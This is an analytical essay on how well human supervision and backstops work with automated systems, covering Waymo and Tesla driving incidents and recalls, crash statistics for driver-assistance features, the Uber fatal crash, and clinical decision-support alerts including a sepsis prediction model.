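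On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Their software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped motorway driving the next day. It recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated their software and began returning them to motorways on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn, when Waymo cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, according to Tiền Phong, which cites Waymo's recall filing. On 5 November, three cars drove into a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that on 6 November a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.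 Waymo tightened its restrictions that day, but three more cars entered a closed lane on 9 November.

California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's motorways on 11 November, calling its driverless operation there an "imminent hazard". Waymo then suspended driverless motorway rides in its other cities. On 19 November it filed another recall and was still working on a remedy (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

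None of these entries caused a collision or an injury, but that is weak evidence that they were safe. Even if the 24 entries in the recall filings were independent, 24 without a collision would be consistent with a collision risk as high as about 12% per entry. The people at risk include construction workers on foot, who expect the cones to keep traffic out.

### Remote assistance

Driverless cars rely on remote assistance when their software is uncertain. At Waymo, the car sends an agent a question and uses the answer to decide what to do. After a crash, agents also call emergency services or direct the car to a safe place to stop.

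On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. It sent an agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent incorrectly replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal crash investigators, does not explain why the agent gave the wrong answer. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo.

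The car would have done better to stay where it was than to act on the supervisor's answer. A supervisor can thus add errors to a machine's output, even when the software has requested help.

Remote assistance also does little about errors that the software doesn't detect. The cars in Phoenix did not recognise the signs closing the ramps, so nothing prompted them to request help. An agent could have caught the error only by monitoring the cars without waiting for a request. Waymo's June remedy included more remote assistance for cars that enter a construction zone, but a car that has entered one has already made the error.

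A company can run many cars with few agents only if the cars rarely need help at the same time. Suppose 1,000 cars each need help about once every two hours, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. On average, just over four agents are busy, so a team of ten can respond almost immediately. Then the traffic lights fail across the city, and each car needs help after every ten minutes of driving. Ten agents can handle only 20 requests a minute, so each car drives for ten minutes and then waits 40 minutes for help. At any moment, about 800 cars are stopped. Preventing this would take nearly 50 agents.

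These numbers are invented, but something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 30% of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed the answers. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) cites company data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes.

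The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that at least three stalled cars got in the way of emergency services. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and emergency crews moved at least two themselves.

The city's emergency staff also struggled to reach Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the state regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". One of the three obstructions delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

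Human drivers also get stuck when traffic lights fail, and the streets were already congested that evening. But a human driver can usually move when a firefighter shouts at them. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the head of George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre rejected the idea that the outage was a rare exception: "California loses power all the time."

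Driverless cars therefore still need human supervision. Some of it comes from remote agents, who may be in another state and must judge a scene without being there. When they can't keep up, police and firefighters have to deal with the cars.

### One fault in thousands of cars

Tired drivers mostly make their errors separately. If each of 1,000 drivers has a 1% chance of making a serious error on a given night, there will be an average of ten errors a night, and only about one night in 600 will have more than 20. If 1,000 driverless cars instead share a fault that makes them all commit a serious error on one night in a hundred, the average is still ten a night, but all 1,000 errors happen on the same night.

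Failures spread over many nights can produce the same crash rate as an equal number at once, but a city may not be able to cope with the second case. Its ambulances, hotlines and tow trucks can handle ten stalled cars a night much more easily than 1,000 at once. The power cut was only a partial example of this, because most of the cars' individual decisions were sound, but the cars all needed the same small group of agents.

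A shared fault can also cause ordinary crashes to repeat. Waymo issued its first recall after two of its cars hit the same truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other (The Independent's *Driverless Waymo taxis blocked from working in new cities after accidents* (2024)). The truck was being towed, which Waymo called a "rare scenario". Two human drivers could also have misjudged the truck, but the first driver's mistake would not have made the second's more likely.

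The advantage of shared software is that a company can correct it in every vehicle. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down, but still drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted its whole fleet that same day from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. The school-bus update of November 2025 took 12 days to reach 3,067 vehicles.

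But a quick update doesn't always fix the fault. Violations around school buses continued after the November update, and cars kept entering closed motorway lanes after both the April changes and the June recall. An update can also create a fault, as the August release did. Shared software is therefore safest when a company tests each release thoroughly and introduces it gradually, so that a new fault affects a few cars before it can affect them all.

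### What reaches the federal crash data

NHTSA's reporting order covers crashes, so it misses most of the failures described here. Teoh and colleagues explain that the agency raised the order's thresholds in June 2025, bringing them closer to those for crashes that human drivers report to the police. Neither version treats an illegal pass or a delayed ambulance as a crash.

| Failure | Collision | Federal crash data |
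|---|---|---|
| Cruise taxi drags a pedestrian | Yes | One crash with an injury |
| Waymo drives on after losing sight of an officer | Yes | One crash, if it met the reporting threshold |
| Waymo cars pass stopped school buses | None known | Nothing |
| Waymo cars enter closed motorway lanes | None known | Nothing |
| Stalled Waymo cars block emergency vehicles | None known | Nothing |

The Arizona Daily Star (2026) checked the federal data for the motorway entries in Phoenix and found no Waymo incidents related to motorway construction, although Waymo's own recall filing lists six. The data do include the death of a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell into the road and was hit by another car.

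Regulators can learn more by asking companies about more than crashes. When NHTSA investigated Cruise, the company identified 1,113 reports that involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Only five involved a collision, and three of those caused an injury. Many of the other conflicts may have been harmless, but a regulator would check them for signs that the cars were not careful enough around people.

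Even when a crash is recorded, the record may not show whether the car was driving carefully. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica after she ran into the road between stopped vehicles, and she had minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the car's speed as 17 mph, below the 25 mph limit. Waymo says the car braked to less than 6 mph before it hit her, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her harder (Motor1, *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*, 2026).

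That claim is about how well the car braked. NHTSA is also investigating whether the car should have been going more slowly, since it was the morning drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby (NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026)). Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so the braking that slowed the car from 17 to 6 mph would have stopped it from just under 16 mph. The crash happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. However, a slower car would also have reached the spot later, so the calculation can't show exactly what would have happened.

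These failures don't cancel out Waymo's lower crash rate. Depending on the benchmark, its cars have had roughly 200 to 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, while the school-bus and closed-lane violations have caused no known injuries. The harm from blocked emergency vehicles is harder to judge, because crash databases don't record patients who get worse while waiting for an ambulance.

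It is also unclear how often human drivers make the same errors. Before deciding on the December 2025 recall, Waymo's safety board considered how often people illegally pass school buses, but the recall report gives no figure. Without one, outsiders can't use the report to check Waymo's claim that its updated cars do better than people.

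## Crash rates when a driver must supervise

Most people who encounter automation on the road do so in their own car. According to IIHS (2024), more than half of the new models on sale in America in 2023 offered partial automation, which the driver must supervise. Almost all new cars that year also had automatic emergency braking, which acts as a backstop for the driver. The crash data strongly favour emergency braking over partial automation.

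### Braking for a driver who hasn't

The largest study of these systems is PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). PARTS is a partnership in which NHTSA and car makers pool data. Nine makers listed the equipment on 98 million cars from model years 2015 to 2023, and researchers matched those cars to police crash reports from 16 states.

The study had no mileage data for the cars, so it compared two kinds of crash. In the relevant kind, the car runs into the vehicle ahead, which automatic braking should prevent. In the control kind, another vehicle runs into the car from behind. The car's own braking system can't stop the vehicle behind it, so the number of control crashes should roughly reflect how much the car is driven in traffic.

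Suppose cars without automatic braking hit the vehicle ahead 900 times and were hit from behind 1,000 times. Cars with automatic braking hit the vehicle ahead 225 times and were hit from behind 500 times. Being hit from behind half as often suggests that the cars with automatic braking were driven half as much, so without the system we would expect them to have hit the vehicle ahead 450 times. The actual number, 225, is 50% lower. The real analysis also adjusted for differences such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

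The table shows the estimated reductions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| System on the car | Crashes it should prevent | Reduction, all such crashes | Reduction, fatal or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Hitting the vehicle ahead | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) |
| Pedestrian braking | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |
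| Lane departure warning only | Leaving the road | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7) | Not significant |
| Warning and lane keeping | Leaving the road | 5.3% (3.1 to 7.4) | Not significant |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centering | Leaving the road | 4.4% (1.3 to 7.4) | 12% (0.9 to 21.2) |

(The first pedestrian figure covers only crashes with a reported injury, because people often don't report the others.)

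The result for automatic braking may exaggerate the benefit. If these cars brake more sharply than people do, other drivers may hit them more often, which would add control crashes. If there were 10% more of them for this reason, the true reduction would be 44%. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, avoided this problem by using mileage from odometer readings instead of control crashes. Nissan Rogues with automatic braking and a collision warning had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes per mile than Rogues without them, almost exactly the PARTS figure.

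Automatic emergency braking also requires very little of the driver. Mueller cites a check of more than 2,000 cars at dealerships that found it switched on in 93% of them. If the system prevents no crashes when it is off, a 49% reduction across all cars implies a reduction of about 53% among those with it on. Newer versions also work better, with a reduction of 51.6% for cars from 2021–2023, compared with 45.5% for those from 2015–2017.

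Braking for pedestrians has been much less effective. An earlier IIHS study that Mueller cites found a reduction of 27%, three times the PARTS figure, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. These systems can be poor at detecting people in the dark, although newer ones have improved. Crashes from behind may also be a poor measure of how often a car passes pedestrians. In 2024, NHTSA required both kinds of braking on nearly all new cars by September 2029, but it now wants to extend the deadline to 2031.

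### Lane centering and the problem of the off switch

Lane keeping nudges the car back when it drifts out of its lane, whereas lane centering, one half of partial automation, steers all the time. In the PARTS data, cars with lane centering left the road about as often as cars with only lane keeping, and the two confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

Only the car with lane centering has a significant reduction in fatal and serious crashes. But the comparison is with cars that have no lane systems, so that car's lane keeping may account for some or all of the reduction. The lower end of the interval is also close to zero.

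The PARTS data showed which systems the factory had fitted, but not which were switched on at the time of the crash. This matters little for automatic braking, which most people leave on, but a great deal for lane centering, which drivers use only on some trips. Suppose lane centering is on in 4% of the situations that lead to road-departure crashes, and prevents half of the crashes in those situations. Fitting it would then reduce total road-departure crashes by 2%, which the study could easily miss. The PARTS result is good evidence that buying a car with lane centering has brought little extra protection so far, but weaker evidence about how well the system works when it is on.

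### BMWs, Nissans and better headlights

Older studies by IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), tried to isolate the effect of partial automation. In 2021, HLDI compared insurance claims for cars with different equipment. Nissan Rogues with automatic braking and a collision warning had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system, brought no further reduction.

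BMWs with a collision warning and automatic braking had 13% fewer of these claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. The cruise control may not explain the larger reduction, because Cicchino found that BMWs with it also had better automatic braking, which used a camera as well as radar and worked at higher speeds. BMW's partial automation brought no significant further reduction.

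Insurance claims include many car-park scrapes, which could hide a benefit on motorways. Cicchino therefore looked at police reports from 17 states and counted only the crashes that partial automation might prevent. This time, ProPILOT Assist appeared to help. Rogues with the system had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes and 44% fewer lane-departure crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance systems. Rogues with automatic braking and adaptive cruise control had 54% fewer front-to-rear crashes.

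She then checked roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where people rarely use the system. Below 37 mph, its lane centering works only if there is a vehicle to follow. The Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had the same advantage on these roads, so something else about the cars or their owners was probably responsible. Headlights are one possible cause, since the difference was greatest in the dark and the Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have the better headlights that Nissan sold in a premium package.

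Cicchino found no significant effect on lane-departure crashes in BMWs. She also cites a study of General Motors' Super Cruise that found no meaningful difference in motorway crash risk between cars with and without it. However, in another study she cites, Cadillac drivers were less likely to brake hard with Super Cruise on than when driving by hand in similar conditions. But hard braking is only a rough guide to crash risk, and a driver who isn't watching may also brake less.

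The cars in these studies are old now, and current systems may do better. But in an overview for IIHS that includes research from 2026, Mueller still writes of partial automation that "we don't know if it improves safety". Its benefit would also be limited if it worked only on motorways. Mueller cites an estimate that preventing every crash on American interstates would reduce road deaths by only 17% and injuries by 9%.

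### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla's own numbers are far more favourable. *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company counted one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot, its partial automation system, in the third quarter of 2025. Teslas driven without Autopilot crashed about once every 963,000 miles. By these figures, Teslas seem to crash six to seven times less often with Autopilot on.

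Much of the gap in crash rates probably comes from where people use the system. Cicchino notes that in 2021 interstates carried 26% of American miles but had only 10% of crashes, so their crash rate per mile was about a third of that on other roads. A system with no effect on safety would therefore appear to cut crashes by about two-thirds if people used it only on interstates. Cicchino also cites an analysis by Goodall, who adjusted Tesla's figures for the amount of motorway driving and found that the crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported.

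Road type may not explain the whole difference. Drivers can also switch the system off when a situation looks difficult, so the hardest miles count as human driving. A fair comparison would need Tesla's records of crashes and mileage on the same roads, in the same conditions, with the system on and off.

Tesla makes a similar claim for Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more advanced system that also handles city streets but, despite its name, must be supervised by the driver. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, says the company advertises nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. The article counts 950 crashes in federal data for January to September 2026 in which a Tesla's driver assistance was in use and an airbag went off. It also says crashes with FSD have grown faster than miles driven.

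City streets made up 42% of FSD miles in Tesla's October report, up from 36% eleven months earlier. If city streets have three times as many crashes per mile as other roads, this change alone would raise the overall crash rate by about 7%. A larger rise would suggest that the software, or the people supervising it, had got worse.

### Drivers who learn the timer

Partial automation could prevent crashes because it doesn't tailgate or drift out of its lane while the driver looks at a phone. These advantages don't show up clearly in crash rates, most likely because drivers pay less attention while using it.

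IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab. In one, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo with partial automation for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the system on than with it off. The researchers had updated the car's software twice, so they divided the drivers into three groups. Two groups became more distracted while using the system in the second half of the month. The third did not, but its members were already distracted more than 30% of the time.

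In the other study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers' attention only through a sensor that detected small turning forces on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected no force for a while, the car displayed a reminder, then sounded alarms. If the driver still did nothing, the car slowed to a stop and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

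The drivers received 3,858 warnings in just over 12,000 miles, or about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, reminders per mile rose by 26%, while escalations to more serious warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how long they could wait before nudging the wheel. In the seconds around each reminder, they looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often than at the start.

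Neither study was large enough to count crashes, and people may choose to look away when the road is empty. But small lapses can matter a lot when the machine makes errors often. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles, and a person driving by hand crashes every 250,000 miles. A supervisor has to catch 96% of the car's errors to match the person driving by hand. If supervisors are distracted 30% of the time, and miss a third of the errors that occur then, they catch only 90%. The car will crash every 100,000 miles, two and a half times as often as the person driving by hand.

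This is Bainbridge's argument about monitoring, applied to a car, but it matters less when the system rarely makes errors. If the same car erred only once in 100,000 miles, the inattentive driver would be safer with the system than without it.

### A few seconds at 70 mph

Drivers who look up still need time to understand the situation and act. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people to take back control of a simulated car at 70 mph, with no emergency ahead. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The median was about four and a half seconds for those who had been watching the road and about six for those who had been reading.

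At 70 mph, a car would travel about 200 feet before the fastest of these drivers took over, about 460 feet before the median driver did, and half a mile before the slowest did. People respond faster in an emergency, so these distances would be shorter if the car were about to crash. However, the car in the experiment asked drivers to take over. A driver who supervises partial automation often has to notice the problem unaided, because a system that has missed a hazard can't warn anyone about it.

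The Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 shows how little time a supervising driver can have to intervene. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The test car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's investigation.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The car's sensors detect Herzberg, and the software classes her as a vehicle |
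| Over the next 4 seconds | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and loses track of her path each time |
| 1.2 seconds before | The software recognises that a collision is imminent, but waits a second before acting |
| 0.2 seconds before | The car sounds an alert and begins to slow |
| 0.02 seconds before | The operator takes hold of the steering |
| Impact | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |
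| 0.7 seconds after | The operator brakes |

Uber had built in the one-second wait to keep the car from braking hard for false alarms, assuming the operator would handle a real emergency. But the operator had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up only about a second before the impact.

The car was traveling at 44 mph and was roughly 360 feet from Herzberg when it detected her. With hard braking, it could have stopped in about 100 feet. An attentive driver might not have seen her that early in the dark, but would probably have had more than one second to react.

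The NTSB blamed the operator's failure to watch the road, and also criticised Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little to address their complacency. The company had recently cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving, to stop the two from interfering with each other, which left no working backup if the operator missed a hazard.

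### Autopilot and Full Self-Driving under investigation

American regulators reached a similar view of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, when NHTSA closed a long investigation. It found that in some circumstances the system's controls and warnings were "insufficient for a driver assistance system that requires constant supervision". Tesla had recalled every vehicle with Autopilot in December 2023, about two million in the United States, to strengthen the controls and warnings with a software update. NHTSA was not convinced that the update had solved the problem and opened a new inquiry into it.

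NHTSA opened a separate investigation into FSD in 2024, after a Tesla with the system on killed a pedestrian. It concerns what happens when glare, fog or dust obscures the cameras' view. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the investigation now covers nine crashes and 3.2 million vehicles. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect that its view was impaired, or did not warn the driver, until immediately before the collision, when even an attentive driver could do very little.

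Tesla updated the software after the pedestrian's death, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which is often the last step before a recall. It also planned to examine six more incidents (NHTSA, 2026), and in July it asked Tesla for further data (NHTSA, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

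NHTSA opened another investigation in October 2025, into traffic violations. TribLive reports that it began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six reports, a Tesla with FSD on ran a red light and then collided with other vehicles in the junction. A supervisor can find this error especially hard to catch, because a car about to run a red light may look like one about to brake until it is too late to stop.

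Several fatal crashes have added to the pressure on Tesla over its driver assistance. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports another, in which a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three more, found in federal filings that November.

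Without mileage data, these deaths don't show that the systems are more dangerous than human drivers. Tesla has redacted much of the detail, so outsiders often can't tell whether the car or the driver made the decisive error. The counts may also be too low. NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of late crash reports from Tesla, which blamed a data-collection fault that it said it had fixed. In the visibility investigation, NHTSA said limits in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting.

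### Tesla's robotaxis in Austin

Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to watch the system and intervene. By mid-January 2026, the cars had been in 14 reported crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles.

Gioino calculates that this is four times the human crash rate by Tesla's benchmark, or eight times by NHTSA's. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs gives a third benchmark, which includes an estimate of unreported crashes. The table also includes the human crash rate that Teoh and colleagues found for Austin.

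| Human benchmark | Human crashes expected in 800,000 miles | Tesla's 14 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes nationwide (one per 500,000 miles) | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Police-reported crashes in Austin (3.48 per million miles) | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Tesla's figure for minor collisions (one per 229,000 miles) | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Nationwide, with unreported crashes (one per 200,000 miles) | 4.0 | 3.5 |

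None of these multiples is reliable, because the robotaxi count includes contacts that few people would report. In two of the 14 crashes, the car backed into an object at 1 or 2 mph. In another, the car was stationary when it and a bus collided. Others were more serious. In one, the car drove straight into a fixed object at 17 mph. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reports two crashes with minor injuries, and Tesla later amended one report to say someone had gone to hospital.

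In the IIHS study, only 17% of the incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars were serious enough for a person to report. If the same share applies to Tesla, about 2.4 of its 14 crashes would be that serious, a rate of 3.0 per million miles, slightly below the human rate in Austin. But Tesla's reports came after NHTSA raised its reporting thresholds, so they probably include fewer trivial contacts than Waymo's did. If half of the 14 crashes were that serious, the rate would be 8.8 per million miles, two and a half times the human rate.

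A comparison with Waymo avoids most of this problem, because both companies report under the same federal order. Tesla's rate was 17.5 reported crashes per million miles, and Waymo's was about 7.4 in the IIHS study. Tesla's 14 crashes are consistent with a long-run rate of about 10 to 29 per million miles, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Tesla also benefited from the higher threshold and from a monitor who presumably prevented some crashes. This suggests the software would have done worse alone, although Waymo drove most of its miles in other cities.

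A person can also introduce errors. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes from reports that Tesla had previously redacted. In July 2025, a monitor asked for help, and a remote operator took control of the car, sped up and drove it over a kerb into a metal fence. In January 2026, a remote operator drove a car into a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Neither crash resulted from a software error. In both cases the operator was driving the car remotely, which goes further than the remote assistance that Waymo's staff give.

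Tesla began to remove the monitors in January 2026. Motorhead counts 24 crashes without them by the end of September, over nearly 2 million miles. That is about 12 crashes per million miles, compared with 17.5 with monitors. The difference may be due to chance, because the ranges consistent with the two counts overlap, or to Tesla's software changes and expansion to other places since, so it doesn't show that the monitors caused crashes. Fifteen of the 24 crashes came in August and September, but without monthly mileage we can't tell whether the cars got worse or just drove more.

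A supervisor cannot take the wheel in the newest vehicle, Tesla's Cybercab. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says that the car, which has no conventional steering wheel or pedals, entered commercial service in Austin on 3 September. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) reports eight crashes in two months. But Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* says that only four happened in driverless taxi service, at about 5 mph or less, and that the two that injured people happened in high-speed tests with a driver on board.

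### Cameras, lockouts and shared steering

Supporters of partial automation can reply that these failures come from poor design, which companies can improve. A steering-wheel sensor detects force, not attention, and about half of the warnings in the AgeLab study of Tesla drivers went to people who had at least one hand on the wheel. A camera pointed at the driver's face can detect whether they are looking at the road, which is much closer to what a supervisor needs to do.

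This is a good reason to use cameras, but there is little evidence that they prevent crashes. Super Cruise has long used a camera to watch the driver, and the study that Cicchino cites found no meaningful change in crash risk for cars that had it. That study compared cars by the equipment they had, not by whether drivers were using it, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. A more basic limit of cameras is that drivers may see a hazard and still fail to intervene, as happened in studies Mueller cites of people who trusted a system too much.

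In the AgeLab study, drivers responded to the first reminder within about three seconds on average, and only 72 of the 3,858 warnings escalated. However, drivers learned to do exactly what the system measured. With a system that measured where they looked, drivers would presumably learn to glance at the road at the right intervals, which is better than nudging the wheel but still falls short of watching the road.

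A lockout, which disables Autopilot for the rest of a trip, is meant for drivers who ignore every warning. The study recorded 16 lockouts, 12 of them for one driver, so they did little to change that driver's behaviour. A longer ban might do more. Even a short lockout makes the driver steer for a while, though whether this is safer depends on how well they drive by hand.

Another approach keeps the driver involved in steering. Some systems switch off lane centering when the driver turns the wheel slightly, while others keep helping as the driver adjusts the car's position, which engineers call cooperative steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a survey of 1,260 owners who watched videos of a car overtaking a pickup with a trailer that was touching the lane line. Owners of cooperative systems were 40% less likely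 than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, and 48% less likely when the pickup had been weaving.

Most owners of both types believed that their system was cooperative, so their expectations alone can't explain the difference. Mueller, who led the survey, suggests that people hesitate to steer when they are used to switching the system back on afterwards. But the cooperative systems came from Ford and Nissan and the others from General Motors and Tesla, and these companies' customers may differ in other ways. People may also act differently on a motorway from how they say they would in an online survey. Cooperative design makes sense and is cheap to adopt, but it still needs to be tested in real traffic.

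## Decision support and errors in patient care

Crash rates measure harm directly, but studies of medical software usually count errors, such as a wrong dose on a chart. Most of these errors never hurt anyone, so a hospital can halve its errors without any visible change in how many patients are harmed.

Much clinical decision support works as a backstop, like automatic emergency braking. It has often reduced errors, but there is much less evidence that it reduces harm.

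### Electronic prescribing

When doctors wrote hospital prescriptions by hand, a nurse or pharmacist had to decipher them, and an impossible dose looked much like a normal one. With electronic prescribing, the doctor must choose a drug, dose and frequency on a screen, and the software can then check the order.

Bates and colleagues (1998), in *Effect of Computerized Physician Order Entry and a Team Intervention on Prevention of Serious Medication Errors*, counted medication errors at a Boston hospital before and after it introduced computerized order entry. They focused on serious errors that nobody caught in time.

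| Uncaught serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that injured a patient | 4.69 | 3.88 | 17% lower |
| Errors that could have injured a patient but did not | 5.99 | 0.98 | 84% lower |
| Total | 10.7 | 4.86 | 55% lower |

The total fell by more than half, but a drop in near misses accounts for 86% of that fall. The drop in injuries was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.37). The system may still have prevented some injuries, but the study can't confirm it.

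Seven years later, two studies suggested that electronic prescribing could also cause harm. *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (Koppel et al., 2005) used interviews and surveys of staff at an American teaching hospital to identify 22 ways in which the hospital's system made errors more likely. For example, the screen showed the tablet sizes that the pharmacy stocked, and some doctors mistook these for recommended doses. Critics replied that the researchers had collected reports of risks without counting actual errors, and had not compared the system with paper prescribing. The study is good evidence that software creates new kinds of error, but it can't show whether the total number of errors rose.

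*Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (Han et al., 2005) reports deaths among children transferred to a Pittsburgh hospital for specialist care. Before the hospital introduced the order entry system, 39 of 1,394 children died (2.8%). In the five months afterwards, 36 of 548 died (6.6%). Staff had previously ordered drugs while a child was still on the way, but the new system did not accept orders until the child had arrived and been registered. Doctors and nurses also spent more time at the computer and less at the bedside.

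A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as sicker children in the later months. A children's hospital in Seattle then installed the same company's software, and the death rate in its intensive care unit went from 4.2% to 3.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The Pittsburgh deaths probably had more to do with how that hospital introduced the system than with electronic prescribing in general. Still, software that prevents dosing errors can lead to deaths if it delays treatment.

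In later trials, decision support also improved care more than patient outcomes. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 108 studies, most of them randomised, with more than a million patients. The systems raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). Only 30 trials reported whether patients reached a clinical target, such as controlled blood pressure, and the median improvement in those trials was 0.3 percentage points.

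### Why clinicians dismiss most alerts

One reason for these modest effects is alert fatigue, in which clinicians dismiss warnings because they see so many unhelpful ones. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

Clinicians can have good reason to override an alert, so a high override rate doesn't prove that they are careless. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), Nanji and colleagues judged that about half of the overrides they reviewed were appropriate. A warning about a drug interaction is no use to a doctor who has already adjusted the dose to allow for it.

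Even accurate software produces mostly false alerts when the condition it detects is rare. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 10,000 patients have a condition. The software flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 patients. That is 495 false alerts, so only about 15% of the 585 alerts are correct. If 1,000 patients had the condition, the same software would produce 900 correct alerts and 450 false ones, so two-thirds would be correct.

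A less sensitive system can therefore help more patients. If clinicians who see mostly false alerts act on only 40% of the correct ones, 36 of the 100 patients benefit. Suppose the hospital then raises the threshold, so that the software flags 70 of the 100 patients and only 1% of the others. It now produces 169 alerts, of which 41% are correct. If clinicians act on 80% of the correct ones, 56 patients benefit, even though the software misses three times as many cases as before.

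### Two sepsis warnings and a trial

Sepsis occurs when the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. It can kill within hours, and early antibiotics improve the chance of survival, so hospitals have a strong reason to want an early warning.

Epic, whose record software many American hospitals use, supplied a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it independently on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

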